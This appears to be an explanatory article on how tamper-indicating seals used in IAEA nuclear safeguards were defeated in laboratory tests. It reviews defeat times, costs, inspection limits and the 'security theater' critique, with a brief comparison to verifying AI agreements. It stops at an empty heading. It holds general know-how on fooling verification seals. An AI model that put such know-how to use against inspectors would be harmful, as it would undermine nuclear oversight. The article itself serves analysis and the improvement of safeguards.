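# Lessons from the defeat of tamper-indicating seals and tags in nuclear safeguards

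## What do seals and tags do in nuclear safeguards?

A tamper-indicating seal records whether someone has opened the container, door or instrument it closes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Its inspectors fasten seals at nuclear sites and return months or years later to look for signs of entry. An intact seal is part of their evidence that no one opened the item in between.

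The evidence that seals provide is weaker than it looks. Roger Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, reported that the team he led at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had found quick and simple ways to beat every seal it analysed, including some used in nuclear safeguards. The IAEA still uses seals, and its experience is relevant to what any verification regime should do when a device it relies on turns out to be breakable. Agreements on AI may face the same problem, because they may also come to depend on chips, cryptographic keys or enclosures that a verifier has to trust in much the same way.

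### Measurements that have to last

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member state without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards, which are checks meant to show that it is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The state declares what material it has and where, and IAEA inspectors test the declaration by visiting, counting and measuring. Some of their instruments measure the enrichment of uranium from its gamma rays, and others estimate the amount of plutonium in a can from the heat it gives off. Johnston and Maerli (2003) stress in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards* that the agency neither owns nor guards the material. The state is responsible for protecting it against thieves.

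A measurement holds only for the moment it is made. Once the inspectors have gone, the state could open a container and take material out, and the agency would not know that its records were wrong. The inspectors could measure everything again at every visit, but that would take a lot of time. Or they could find a way to know that nobody has touched the container since they last looked. This is called *continuity of knowledge*, which is unbroken evidence that an item is still what it was when inspectors last verified it. Seals and cameras, which the field groups under the name *containment and surveillance*, help to supply that evidence.

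Johnston recounts that inventors patented cheap disposable seals for railway boxcars in the 1880s and 1890s. If the seal was intact when the train arrived, nobody had to take an inventory of the cargo. A safeguards seal on a cask of nuclear material saves the same labour.

### Seals, locks, alarms and tags

A seal leaves evidence of entry for someone to find later. People confuse it with a lock, which delays and discourages intruders, or an alarm, which alerts guards during a break-in and is worth the expense only if they are near enough to come. The IAEA has no guards of its own at the sites it inspects, so finding evidence afterwards is usually the best it can do. Johnston objects to the words "tamper-proof" and even "tamper-resistant" because a seal only has to show that tampering happened. Many seals break easily, which is fine as long as they are hard to repair. *Chain of Custody, Tags,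 Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures*, a resource page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, likewise states that a seal need not prevent access and must only record permanently and unambiguously that access took place.

A *tag* is any feature, natural or applied, that identifies one particular object or container. The simplest tags are serial numbers and bar codes. A tag alone does not show whether anyone has opened the container.

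A seal is of little use without a tag, a unique identifier that the inspector has to compare with a record made when the seal was applied. If all seals of one make were identical, someone could cut the seal, remove material and close the container with a new seal of the same make, and the inspector would find nothing wrong. With the metal-strap seals that descend from the boxcar designs, a wrong serial number counts as evidence of tampering, just as a damaged or missing seal does.

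Someone also has to do the comparing, because a broken seal alerts nobody if the container is never visited. Johnston mentions inspectors who claim to have checked a seal when they have not, and calls this a real problem for many tamper-detection programmes, though he does not single out the IAEA.

A broken seal shows that something happened, though possibly only an accident with a forklift. An intact seal means either that nobody opened the container or that somebody did and hid it well. The harder an opening is to hide, the more confident the inspector can be that the container was never opened. If the check would catch nine openings out of ten, and untouched seals always pass, then finding the seal intact cuts the odds that someone got in to a tenth of what they were before. If an adversary can hide every opening, finding the seal intact leaves the odds unchanged. A seal that can be defeated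 may fall anywhere between these cases, so knowing that someone once defeated it is not enough to determine how useful it is.

To *defeat* a seal is to open and reclose it, or replace it with a counterfeit, without being detected. Tearing a seal off a container does not defeat it, because the next inspector will notice. To defeat a tag is to copy it or move it to another object without being detected. Whether a trick counts as a defeat therefore depends on how carefully somebody looks. A crude forgery may pass a quick look in a dim storage hall but fail under a microscope.

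For that reason, nobody can assess a seal apart from its *use protocol*, which covers everything people do with the seal from manufacture to disposal, including installation, inspection, record-keeping and inspector training. Manufacture and disposal matter because an adversary who can reach a seal before its first use can build in a flaw, and one who can collect discarded seals can use their parts to make counterfeits. Johnston concludes that a modest seal used carefully can detect tampering better than a sophisticated one used badly.

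### The life of a metal seal

The seal the IAEA has traditionally used most is the E-CAP metal seal, or CAPS, which dates from the 1960s. It is made of copper and brass, is no larger than a coin, and has no battery or moving parts. The IAEA describes it as a general-purpose, single-use loop seal.

The seal has a metal base, a double copper cap and a length of multistranded wire. The inside surfaces of the cap and base carry unique markings, which are the seal's real identifier. The agency records them for later comparison. At the site, the inspector runs the wire around whatever has to stay shut, threads it through the seal and snaps the cap onto the base. This closes the wire into a loop and hides the markings inside the seal. To get into the container, someone has to cut the wire, find slack in it, get the cap off the base or go in through another part of the container.

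When an inspector returns, they first check by eye and hand that the wire is whole and that the enclosure shows no sign of entry, since someone could cut into the enclosure without breaking the seal. If all is well, the inspector cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the markings inside the cap and base with the record. A match indicates that this is the seal the agency attached, and a mismatch indicates that somebody has swapped it.

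The on-site check can catch rough handling, but it cannot establish whether the seal is the original, because the evidence for that is inside the seal. The inspector does not fully know whether the container stayed shut until the seal has been checked in Vienna, and by then a new seal may already be in place at the site. In 2022 the IAEA demonstrated a successor seal that inspectors can verify on site.

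Other seals use a loop of optical fibre instead of wire. In a passive fibre-optic seal, the loop is a bundle of fibres. The inspector photographs the end of the bundle when closing the seal and again at a later visit, and the two pictures differ if anyone has cut or replaced the bundle. An electronic (or active) fibre-optic seal runs on a battery and sends a pulse of light around the loop at intervals. If the pulse does not arrive, the seal records a cut or disconnection.

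### What seals protect, and on what scale

IAEA inspectors put seals on containers and casks of nuclear material, on hatches to rooms, and on critical equipment in the facilities. They also seal the housings of the agency's own cameras and other instruments, which stay at the sites between visits. These seals are one way the agency finds out whether anyone has interfered with the instruments.

In 2025, the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field. These are the latest totals, from a video the agency showed at its safeguards symposium in Vienna in November 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA gave a higher figure of 27,900 seals for 2021. It separately reported verifying more than 17,000 passive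 seals, which are simple and unpowered, that year. If both figures were counted the same way, roughly three in five seals were passive.

The IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states in 2025 and did field work at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to its annual safeguards statement as summarised in *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a news report from Egypt's Sada El-Balad. A year earlier it counted just over 1,300 sites. Xinhua's article gives 191 states, which is probably the number with agreements in force, since the IAEA also put that number at 191 in the middle of 2025.

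The IAEA needs seals because a typical site has no inspector in it on most days of the year. Nearly 3,000 verifications a year at 1,400 sites average about two per site, with some eight seals to check each time, though real sites differ a great deal from the average. The agency could not easily increase its presence, since in the early 2020s it had a core group of about 275 inspectors whom it regularly sent into the field.

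Seals let the agency keep relying on earlier measurements, so they help only with material it already knows about. Finding a hidden plant takes other methods. In its conclusions for 2025, the agency found that *all* nuclear material had stayed in peaceful activities in 75 states, Sada El-Balad reports. For another 63 states with the same type of agreements in force, it could vouch only for *declared* material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material or activities. Better seals would not have moved a state from the second group to the first.

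### The host state as adversary

Most people who buy seals worry about thieves. A government that seals its own plutonium stores has the same concern, since it is protecting its property, in its own building, against a disloyal employee or a gang from outside. Johnston and Maerli argue that international safeguards reverse nearly all of these conditions. The party that might cheat is the state under inspection, called the *host state*. It owns the material, the building and the wall on which the agency's camera hangs, and it controls the guards and fences that would help against a thief.

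Johnston and Maerli estimate that a state also has a million to a billion times the people and money of a small group. That figure reflects size more than skill at opening seals, and no government would spend its whole budget on one container. They make the more telling point that a state able to run a nuclear programme already has a scientific establishment, and has or can hire specialists in covert entry, electronics and encryption.

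A host state also has more time to defeat a seal than a burglar does. Its staff are always on the site, often alone with the agency's equipment, and evidence of cheating may not come to light until months afterwards. The state can spend a week on one seal, after ruining a dozen others for practice if it can get them. Laboratory defeats achieved in minutes and on small budgets therefore, if anything, understate what a state could do.

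Inspectors cannot rely much on keeping a seal's design secret. A host state has legitimate worries about safety and espionage, and it can insist on understanding and approving any hardware that foreigners bring into its plants. For similar reasons, the host's own personnel may sometimes have to attach the seal while the inspectors watch. A seal for international use therefore has to work even though the adversary knows how it is built and may have handled it.

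Officials who tamper with seals on their government's orders have less reason to fear being caught than a thief, who risks prison or being shot. They are being loyal to their government and will probably come to no harm. The state itself may be able to avoid consequences by stalling or bargaining.

Johnston and Maerli complain that the equipment did not reflect all this. The metal seal and another design, the T-1, were designed for domestic use in the United States, and the IAEA adopted them later. Staff at the American national laboratories maintained that the seals had first been modified for IAEA use, but Johnston's team examined the modified versions and judged the changes very minor. Johnston's own judgement is the only one in the article on how much the seals were re-engineered. Either way, the worry remains that a seal good enough to use against a warehouse thief may well be inadequate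 against a government.

Treating the host as the adversary is a design assumption and does not imply that the host is cheating. The agency drew conclusions for 179 states in 2025, and most of its dealings with them are cooperative. They have to be, because states would leave a treaty regime that treated them as criminals. Inspectors also have advantages. Their employer sends them to find problems, whereas a security guard who reports a hole in his employer's fence may get little thanks. Johnston and Maerli think safeguards can still be useful despite openness, provided that inspectors choose their tags and seals well and use them correctly.

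They were less comfortable with the IAEA's practice of storing verification equipment and calibration standards unattended inside the facilities, often under seal, because they doubted that the seals of the time gave enough protection. The risk extends beyond a single container, since someone who can defeat the seal on a camera housing may be able to tamper with the camera the agency uses to monitor the room, including other seals.

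## How easily were the seals defeated in laboratory tests?

Johnston formed his low opinion of the seals over years of trying to defeat them. From 1992 he led the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos, which worked for more than two dozen government agencies and companies. In a *vulnerability assessment*, testers act as adversaries and try to find and demonstrate ways to defeat a device or programme, and they suggest remedies. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, lists among the team's members an artist, a former car-body repairman, an industrial psychologist, physicists, mechanical technicians and students.

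The testers worked through twelve steps. They began by finding out how people really used the seal, talking to low-level staff as well as managers. Then they played with the seal, thought up attacks without criticising any of them, however absurd, and played with it some more before discarding the hopeless ideas. They developed the promising ones far enough to judge whether they would work, and devised countermeasures. The last four steps were to perfect the attacks, demonstrate them, and rigorously test both the attacks and the countermeasures. Sponsors rarely wanted to pay for these four steps because they were slow and expensive and made security managers uncomfortable, so some of the results are less well proven than others.

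### From 79 seals to 244

In *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, Johnston, Garcia and Grace (1995) reported that they had found rapid, low-tech ways to defeat all 79 passive seal designs they examined. Some of these seals were in use, or under consideration, for nuclear security, weapons control and accounting for nuclear material.

By 1996 the team had defeated 94 seals, including three electronic ones. Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* lists 28 adhesive tapes, the largest group, followed by 18 metal cables and 13 plastic seals. Only ten were wire loops or passive fibre-optic seals, the types that most resemble the IAEA's passive seals. The team demonstrated 132 defeats, between one and three per seal. These took from three seconds to 125 minutes, with an average of 4.3 minutes. Equipment for a first attack cost between 15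 cents and $750, with an average of $56. In most cases the attacker opened the seal, closed it again and repaired the damage, according to *Breaking and Entering Is Their Business*, a 1997 press release from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) raised the total to 198 designs and 289 demonstrated defeats, and again every seal was defeated. *Towards Better Tamper & Intrusion Detection* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2003), presented at a symposium on security seals, reported the averages.

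The largest set of results covers 393 attacks on 244 seal designs, with between one and eight attacks per seal. Johnston (2006) published it in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, an article for utility companies, which use seals on their meters. He added that the team had looked at about 200 more seals in less detail, with similar results. Johnston and Warner were still presenting the same figures in 2010, in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*. By then the team was at Argonne National Laboratory, another American government laboratory.

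These numbers are a running total. Johnston and Garcia describe the 94 seals as an extension of the 79. A library abstract of the 2002 report calls its 198 seals "additional", but adding them to the earlier 94 would give 292, more than the 244 that Johnston counted four years later. The rounds therefore overlap heavily and are not four independent confirmations.

| Results as of | Designs | Defeats | Attack time, mean / median | Tools and supplies, mean / median | Time to devise, mean / median |
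|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 94 | 132 | 4.3 min / – | $56 / – | – |
| 2003 | 198 | 289 | 3.9 min / 1.4 min | $126 / $8 | 6.1 h / 36 min |
| 2006 | 244 | 393 | 1.4 min / 43 s | $78 / $5 | 2.3 h / 12 min |

The 2006 average in the last row is not comparable with the earlier ones. The 1996 and 2003 averages included every demonstrated attack, even the slow ones, while in 2006 Johnston averaged only the fastest attack on each seal. That choice is sensible, since an adversary in a hurry would also choose the fastest attack, but it means the fall from 3.9 minutes to 1.4 is not evidence that seals got worse or the team got better.

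Each of the 244 designs could be defeated within about half an hour using the fastest attack found for it. An attack on at least one seal in the 1996 group took over two hours, so the team must have already had a faster attack on that seal or found one later. A measured defeat time is only an upper limit, because someone may later find a faster attack.

### What the clock and the bill leave out

All the times are for one person, well practised in the attack, working alone with low-tech methods. Johnston and Garcia use "low-tech" to mean fairly cheap tools and supplies that the general public can buy, plus, where necessary, an ordinary machine shop and any help that the seal's manufacturer or user would give to anyone. Some attacks took the manual skill of an average artist or artisan, but many did not. The attacker could carry everything needed, sometimes hidden in one hand. An assistant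 would have sped up some attacks and got in the way in others.

A presenter's note to Johnston (2006), in *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, defines attack time as "time actually spent at the container". This excludes practice and any earlier preparation, such as making a counterfeit at a workbench, which may take hours. The team took an average of 2.3 hours, with a median of 12 minutes, to think of an attack that eventually worked, but Johnston adds that becoming proficient often took much longer. The 43 seconds are therefore a good guide to how long an intruder would need at the container, but not to the total effort.

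The first attack on a seal design costs more than later ones because the attacker keeps the tools. For the 244 designs, tools and supplies for the first attack cost $78 on average, with a median of $5. Attacking another seal of the same design then cost 62 cents on average, with a median of 9 cents (Johnston's magazine article of the same year gives the median as 5 cents).

In each of these pairs the mean is far above the median because a minority of seals took much more time or money than the rest. The median is the figure for the seal in the middle, so it stays the same even if the most difficult seal becomes harder to defeat, while the mean rises. For example, if nine seals cost $5 each to attack and a tenth costs $735, the median is $5 and the mean is $78, the same figures the team reported.

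If half the seals cost $5 or less to attack and the overall mean was $78, the other half must have cost at least $151 on average. By the same arithmetic, the slower half of the attacks took at least two minutes on average to carry out, and the half that took longest to devise averaged at least 4.4 hours. In the 2003 figures, tools and supplies for an attack cost between 2 cents and $3,000, and devising one took between five seconds and ten days.

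Most seals were very easy to defeat, but some took real work. Anyone choosing a seal for a plutonium store would want to know which seals were harder to defeat, but the averages don't show this, and the team did not single out products in its published results.

### What counted as a defeat

Whether an attack defeats a seal depends on how carefully someone inspects it, so Johnston counted a seal as defeated when the attack reliably went undetected under the inspection procedure used for that application. If the team had no particular user in mind, it followed the manufacturer's recommended procedure, and if the manufacturer had none, the team devised one that seemed typical.

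That is a fair minimum, but it treats a crude forgery and a perfect one alike. Johnston and Garcia, in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, therefore sort defeats into four categories, according to the inspection that the tampered seal would survive:

1. A type 1 defeat fools an inspector who follows the usual or recommended procedure.
2. A type 2 defeat fools an inspector who examines the outside of the seal with unusual care.
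3. A type 3 defeat fools an inspector who opens the seal and examines it carefully inside and out.
4. A type 4 defeat fools specialists who use state-of-the-art forensic techniques.

The gaps between these categories vary from seal to seal. The IAEA's routine check of a metal seal already covers the markings inside it, so an attack that passes must meet much of the standard for a type 3 defeat. A type 1 defeat of a plastic strap may mean very little if a warehouse clerk only glances at the strap.

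Johnston and Garcia put about 15% of the 289 defeats, or some 43 attacks, in type 4, the category they used when they could not identify any method that would reveal the tampering. They concede that nobody can prove an attack belongs there, because a method unknown to them might expose it. The 15% partly reflects what the team knew about forensics around 2002, and better forensics could shrink it. For most of the other defeats, the team could presumably think of an examination that would reveal the tampering, though inspectors might never carry it out.

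Johnston reports how the team judged whether each of the 393 attacks would escape detection. For 7% of them, the team ran rigorous blind or double-blind tests with the seal's actual users or inspectors. For another 7%, users examined attacked seals in a less formal test and could not detect the tampering. The team demonstrated 22% of the attacks to users, who agreed that they were viable, and for 30% a briefing was enough to convince users. For the remaining 34%, the team had no user or application to test against and relied on its own experience.

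Only about 28 of the 393 attacks went through the strictest kind of test, and the team alone judged about 134. Users' agreement that an attack would work is some evidence, since people who depend on a seal have little reason to concede that it is weak, but it doesn't show that they would have failed to spot the attack. Johnston argues that a simple, quick and cheap attack does not need an extremely realistic test, though he accepts that a difficult one does. This is reasonable up to a point. The team has good evidence that an attacker can open and reclose these seals quickly, but weaker evidence of how often an alert inspector would miss the result.

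The team did publish the outcome of one test, held at a seals symposium in 2006. About 70 specialists in tamper detection tried to pick out the food and drug packages that an undergraduate on the team had quickly tampered with using ordinary tools. They did no better than random guessing. However, consumer packaging is a weak form of seal and usually has no unique identifier to compare with a record, so the test is better evidence of how well people spot tampering by eye than of how well safeguards equipment works.

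The team did not test a random sample of seals. Johnston estimates that more than 5,000 types exist, and the team studied those it had, often because a sponsor used or was considering them. He has generalised cautiously, writing in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* (2001) that most current seals appear highly vulnerable to simple and rapid attacks, and that improvements to the seals or their use could change this.

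### Did expensive or high-tech seals do better?

Before the studies, the team expected the most expensive seals to be the hardest to defeat. The most expensive of the 244 designs cost about 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, a range wide enough to test this.

Johnston and Warner fitted a straight line to the 393 attacks, with the price of the seal on one axis and the time to defeat it on the other. The slope was 270 milliseconds per dollar. A seal costing $100 more therefore resisted, on average, for

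100 × 0.27 seconds = 27 seconds longer.

Even this half-minute is only a loose tendency. The correlation coefficient, *r*, was 0.10, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that all the points lie exactly on a rising line. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in defeat times associated with price, which is only 1%. With 393 attacks, 0.10 is about the smallest correlation that a standard significance test would distinguish from zero, and the test overstates the evidence here because many of the attacks were on the same seals. A buyer comparing a $1 seal with a $101 seal would learn almost nothing from the prices about which one was safer.

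The earlier rounds gave nearly the same result, with a correlation of 0.08 in 1996 and 0.12 in 2003, but the rounds overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Johnston and Garcia found in 1996 that among seals costing less than a dollar, the more expensive ones took no longer to defeat. They also found that each extra dollar in the price of a seal was associated with about 50 cents more in the cost of the first attack. This favors the attacker, who can reuse most of the equipment, while the defender pays the extra dollar for every seal.

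When prices range from pennies to hundreds of dollars, the few most expensive seals largely determine the position of the fitted straight line. The comparison also covers only seals as people made and used them at the time, so it does not show that spending money on better design or inspector training would be wasteful.

A seal's level of technology predicted its security only slightly better than its price did. When Johnston and Warner plotted defeat time against level of technology, each step up their scale added 170 milliseconds. That figure depends on how they numbered the levels, so the correlation is easier to interpret. It was 0.19, which means technology accounted for less than 4% of the variation in defeat time. In *Nuclear safeguards and security* (2005), Johnston, Warner and colleagues say that high-tech electronic seals are often *easier* to defeat than many cheap mechanical ones.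 One reason Johnston gives is that inspectors tend to believe the electronic reader even when the seal shows obvious signs of tampering.

The evidence on electronic seals was thin for a long time, though. Only three of the 94 seals in the 1996 study were electronic, and only six of the 198 in the 2003 figures were active. All six were defeated, and by then the team had identified attacks on four other active seals but had not yet demonstrated them. The six defeats show that electronics do not make a seal safe, but they are too few to rank electronic seals as a class against mechanical ones.

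### How many of the seals were nuclear?

More than half of the 244 designs were in use for what Johnston calls critical applications. Sources differ on how many were in nuclear use. According to the 2003 slides, at least 16% of the 198 seals, or about 32, were in use or under serious consideration for nuclear safeguards. In 2005 Johnston and colleagues counted at least 20 seals then in use for nuclear applications somewhere in the world, plus others under consideration, and reported defeating all of them. According to Johnston's 2006 slides, about 19% of the 244, or 46, played a role in nuclear safeguards, while Johnston's magazine article describes 46 as *in use* for that purpose.

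Differences in counting may explain part of the increase from 20 to 46. "At least 20" is a minimum, and the 2005 paper kept seals under consideration separate, whereas the magazine article's phrase "play a role" could cover both groups. The team had also continued to study new seals. But the article does not mention seals under consideration, and "nuclear applications" is if anything broader than "nuclear safeguards", so the earlier figure should be the larger one, and the gap remains unexplained.

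The team defeated every seal, whether the count is 20 or 46, and none required a high-tech attack. Neither number is a count of the IAEA's seals, though, because "somewhere in the world" includes countries that seal their own material against thieves.

### Tests by other people

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one group, which also designed seals that it thought were better. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton University and an expert witness in a lawsuit over New Jersey's voting machines, provided an outside check. In autumn 2008 the state told the court that it would secure the machines with more seals. It added tape, a wire seal and a screw cap to the plastic strap already in use. Appel writes in *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, that all of these were types that Johnston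 and Garcia had called easy to defeat.

Appel had read Johnston's work but had never tried to defeat a seal himself. According to his account on Freedom to Tinker, he defeated all of the seals after about a day of thinking and experimenting in his basement workshop. He reported this to the court, and in January 2009 the state replaced those seals with new ones, as he recalls in Princeton CITP's *The trick to defeating tamper-indicating seals*. Appel later concluded in *Security Seals on Voting Machines*, much as Johnston had, that attackers can usually defeat seals easily, given how people typically make and use them.

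Appel's day in the basement is useful evidence because he was a beginner. Johnston's averages describe a practised attacker on a team with years of experience, and most people might not be able to match them. Appel took longer than the team's 12-minute median to work out his attacks, but he had several seals to defeat and no experience. However, his seals were cheap commercial ones, and it helped that he had read that such seals were easy to beat.

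All the defeat figures above for seals in nuclear use come from Johnston's team. Sandia National Laboratories, another American weapons laboratory, issued a test report on safeguards seals in 1995. Johnston and Garcia cite it in their 1996 paper only for background on what seals are and what they are for. They do not compare its results with their own.

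## Do the laboratory defeats show that safeguards seals fail in use?

A seal defeated in the laboratory may still work in a plutonium store. The laboratory result applies there only if the IAEA uses that seal or one much like it, its inspectors would miss the traces of the attack, the state could do on site what the testers did in private, and nothing else at the site would reveal that the seal had been opened. Johnston's team had good evidence for some of these conditions and very little for others.

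### Were they the right seals?

Most of the 244 designs were unrelated to nuclear inspection. The team tested commercial tapes and straps, seals that governments use domestically, and some seals that international inspectors use. Outsiders cannot look up how the IAEA's metal seal performed.

The mixing matters less because the team also defeated every seal in nuclear use that it studied. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced in 1997 that the IAEA had asked the team to consult. Johnston and Warner later listed the IAEA as a sponsor, along with Euratom, which inspects civil nuclear sites in the European Union, but they do not say what the work was.

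In Computerwoche's *Gaping security flaw exposed on anti-tamper devices*, Michaud, who had worked on the Argonne team training IAEA inspectors, said that commercial types of seal are also used on containers that may hold nuclear devices or waste. He did not say who applies them, and it could be national authorities.

The defeat of every seal also needs careful interpretation. Johnston and Garcia hold that every security device has several vulnerabilities and that an assessment which finds none is worthless. Testers who believe this will probably keep looking until they find something, so we should expect them to defeat all or nearly all the seals, whether the seals are good or bad. The time they needed and how careful an inspection the attacked seals would survive are more informative. The median time to think of a successful attack was only 12 minutes, but how the attacked seals would fare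 under inspection is much less certain.

### Would an inspector notice?

Johnston and Garcia describe a defeat as a matter of degree and probability. Inspectors sometimes miss crude attacks and catch subtle ones. To estimate how often inspectors miss an attack, testers have to mix attacked seals with untouched ones and give them to inspectors who don't know which are which. Sponsors were rarely willing to pay for such tests, so the team had no measured miss rate for most of the attacks.

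The tests that did take place probably made inspectors look better than they are. Johnston and Garcia complain that security managers often sent their best inspectors instead of average ones. The inspectors knew they were being tested, were on high alert and often did not follow their usual procedure.

Inspectors in the laboratory tests may also have been too suspicious. An inspector can pass a seal that someone has attacked or report tampering where there was none, and trying hard to avoid one mistake leads to more of the other. In a test, a false alarm has no consequences. Johnston describes an experiment in which his team used ancient materials to forge the impressions that seals leave in clay, then asked volunteers to pick out the forgeries. The volunteers knew that only a small minority of the impressions were forged, yet they called far too many fake and were wrong nearly a third of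 the time. If a fifth of the impressions were forged, someone who called them all genuine would have been wrong only a fifth of the time.

At a nuclear site, by contrast, inspectors have reason to accept a doubtful seal. Johnston and Maerli expect that the international row likely to follow an accusation of tampering would raise the standard of evidence, so an inspector who is unsure about a scratch may well let it pass. The IAEA partly remedies this for its metal seals, because staff in Vienna examine them again and an inspector can report a doubt without accusing anyone. Johnston and Garcia accept that a high rate of false alarms may do little harm where forensic examination can reliably identify them afterwards.

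The team's one published test of modern inspectors, the 2006 symposium test, used food and drug packages rather than nuclear seals. Some 70 specialists (72 in Johnston's article, 71 in Johnston and Warner's slides) did no better than chance at identifying which packages a student had tampered with. Neither account gives the number of packages or the scores, but the group was large enough for the result to be informative. If each specialist judged only one package, with an even chance of guessing correctly, a group of 71 whose true accuracy was 70% would clearly beat chance in about nine out of ten such tests.

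Johnston thinks, though, that manufacturers often design consumer packaging less to detect tampering than to show due diligence and reduce jury awards. Fairly often, the only notice that a package has a seal is on the seal itself, so if someone removes it cleanly, the buyer can't tell that anything is missing, whereas an IAEA inspector knows that there should be a seal.

The test therefore gives no estimate of how often the IAEA would miss an attack on a metal seal. The agency's inspectors may do better than most, since the Argonne team trained some of them.

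### What could a state do that the testers could not?

Clients often gave Johnston and Garcia only one seal and wanted it back undamaged, whereas a good assessment takes dozens of samples, if not hundreds, and destroys some of them. Clients also limited the time and money, so the team had to choose which of hundreds of possible attacks to pursue. A state would not be bound by a client's budget or deadline. It might have more trouble getting samples, since most seal manufacturers give theirs away and the IAEA presumably does not, but it has the agency's seals on its own premises for months or years.

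Some attacks are also very hard to reproduce in a test. Burglars can set off a bank's alarm night after night until the police stop hurrying, or watch until a guard makes a mistake. The staff of a nuclear plant are there all year and can wait for a careless inspection, which a team of testers with a deadline cannot do.

A state might also get help from the people who attach the seal or from inside the inspectorate. Johnston and colleagues warn that when plant staff attach the seal and inspectors only watch, the staff can leave it not fully closed or secretly substitute another one. They also criticised the IAEA for doing little or no background checking on its employees, including inspectors, a complaint Johnston (2014) repeated in a letter to *Physics Today*. The team's attack times are for one person working alone, so they do not account for help from a bribed inspector.

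Even without these limits, testers could not know when to stop. Johnston and Garcia point out that the best attack on a seal may never be found, or other testers or an adversary may find it later.

A state does have one handicap. A tester who botches an attack can throw the seal away and start again, but a state that botches one has a damaged IAEA seal to explain. It also has to succeed with every container it opens. Suppose it opens ten containers, and inspectors catch only one attack in ten. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten attacks go unnoticed is

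0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

The state would therefore be more likely than not to get caught, even though each seal, taken alone, fails nine times out of ten.

This result depends heavily on independence. If the attack leaves no trace that the agency's procedure could reveal, the inspectors will miss it on all ten containers. That would be a *common-mode failure*, in which one weakness makes several devices or measures fail together. The type 4 defeats might be examples, because the team could think of no examination that would reveal the tampering.

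A seal can deter cheating without being perfect, as Johnston himself has said. In *Safeguarding This and Verifying That*, Maerli and Johnston (2002) contrast the IAEA's task with that of a state protecting its own material against theft, where a single failure could be disastrous. International safeguards do not have to be 100% reliable to discourage a government from cheating, but they do have to be good enough to detect diversion within a reasonable time, and governments have to believe that they are. Publishing defeat times of under a minute presumably weakens that belief.

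### Would anything else reveal the opening?

When Los Alamos announced the team's results in 1997, it added that seals are only one part of a security programme, and that a defeated seal does not automatically mean the whole programme has failed. Johnston and Garcia likewise say that people rarely use seals in isolation. This is probably the best reason not to judge safeguards by the laboratory results alone, but it applies less to the IAEA than to most users of seals. Johnston and Garcia's examples of other layers are fences, guards and intrusion detectors. At a site under IAEA inspection, these belong to the host state and will not stop it from opening its own containers.

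The agency can count only on measures it controls, such as its cameras and repeat measurements, and only as far as the state cannot defeat those too. Johnston and colleagues believed in 2005 that many kinds of surveillance equipment and radiation monitors were highly vulnerable to spoofing, but they did not give test results comparable to those for seals. Johnston and Garcia say that how such layered measures interact can be extraordinarily difficult to analyse, which makes it hard to claim either that the other measures make up for a weak seal or that they don't.

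### The charge of security theater

In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, Johnston and Warner criticised whole programmes as well as devices. After studying many hundreds of seals and many programmes that use them, they concluded that the seal programmes of many organisations, nuclear and non-nuclear, are largely "security theater", the security writer Bruce Schneier's term for measures that make people feel safer but provide little or no actual security. They argued that the seals typically have serious design flaws, the protocols for using them are inadequate, and the people who install and inspect them almost always lack the training and practice to detect tampering reliably.

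This is a better argument for failure in use than the laboratory defeats are, because it covers the people as well as the hardware. But it is based on what the two men saw as consultants, and they give no figures for how inspectors performed.

They back it up with a checklist of 25 attributes that they commonly find in security theater. Some concern the promoters, who may have a conflict of interest, take great pride in the technology or call it nearly impossible to defeat. Others concern how an organisation treats criticism, for instance whether it ignores or punishes people who ask questions. A few are about the measure itself, such as a vague use protocol or the lack of a clearly defined adversary. Johnston and Warner then counted how many attributes applied to three measures used in nuclear security or arms control:

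| Measure | Attributes that typically apply | Further attributes that sometimes apply |
|---|---|---|
| Seals in a typical nuclear programme | 16 of 25 (64%) | 6 (24%) |
| Information barriers, which measure secret nuclear items and show inspectors only an unclassified result | 17 of 25 (68%) | 5 (20%) |
| Two-person rule, which requires more than one person to be present for sensitive work | 6 of 25 (24%) | 5 (20%) |

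The percentages look more exact than they are. Every attribute counts equally, and the people who wrote the checklist also did the scoring. Many of the attributes would not make a seal easier to open. For example, one is that the developers are mostly engineers, which is presumably also true of many good devices.

The scoring is also hard to follow in places. Johnston and Warner mark seals down because no vulnerability assessor has examined them closely, and also because assessors arrive only when the design is nearly finished. These complaints can hardly both be true of the same seal, though both may be fair across the industry. Yet they do not mark seals down for the confusion of domestic with international safeguards, even though Johnston and Maerli had made that complaint about the IAEA's metal seal.

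Johnston and Warner concede much of this. They call the label a value judgement, say that the choice of attributes is open to debate, and accept that some of them may apply to highly effective measures. They still consider a thorough vulnerability assessment the best way to find out whether a measure is theater, so the checklist is most useful as a reason to commission one.

Johnston and Warner also grant that security theater has its uses. It may deter an attacker for a while by making a target look well protected, and it can reassure the public while something better is under development. In arms control it can build trust and give negotiators something easy to agree on before they take up stricter measures. Perhaps most importantly, it gives inspectors an excuse to be inside nuclear facilities, where they can learn a good deal informally. An inspector who comes to check a worthless seal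 may still notice a new pipe or hear something from a technician. Johnston and Warner worry that people may mistake theater for real security, or come to prefer it because it is cheaper and less painful.

### How do the defenders of seals reply?

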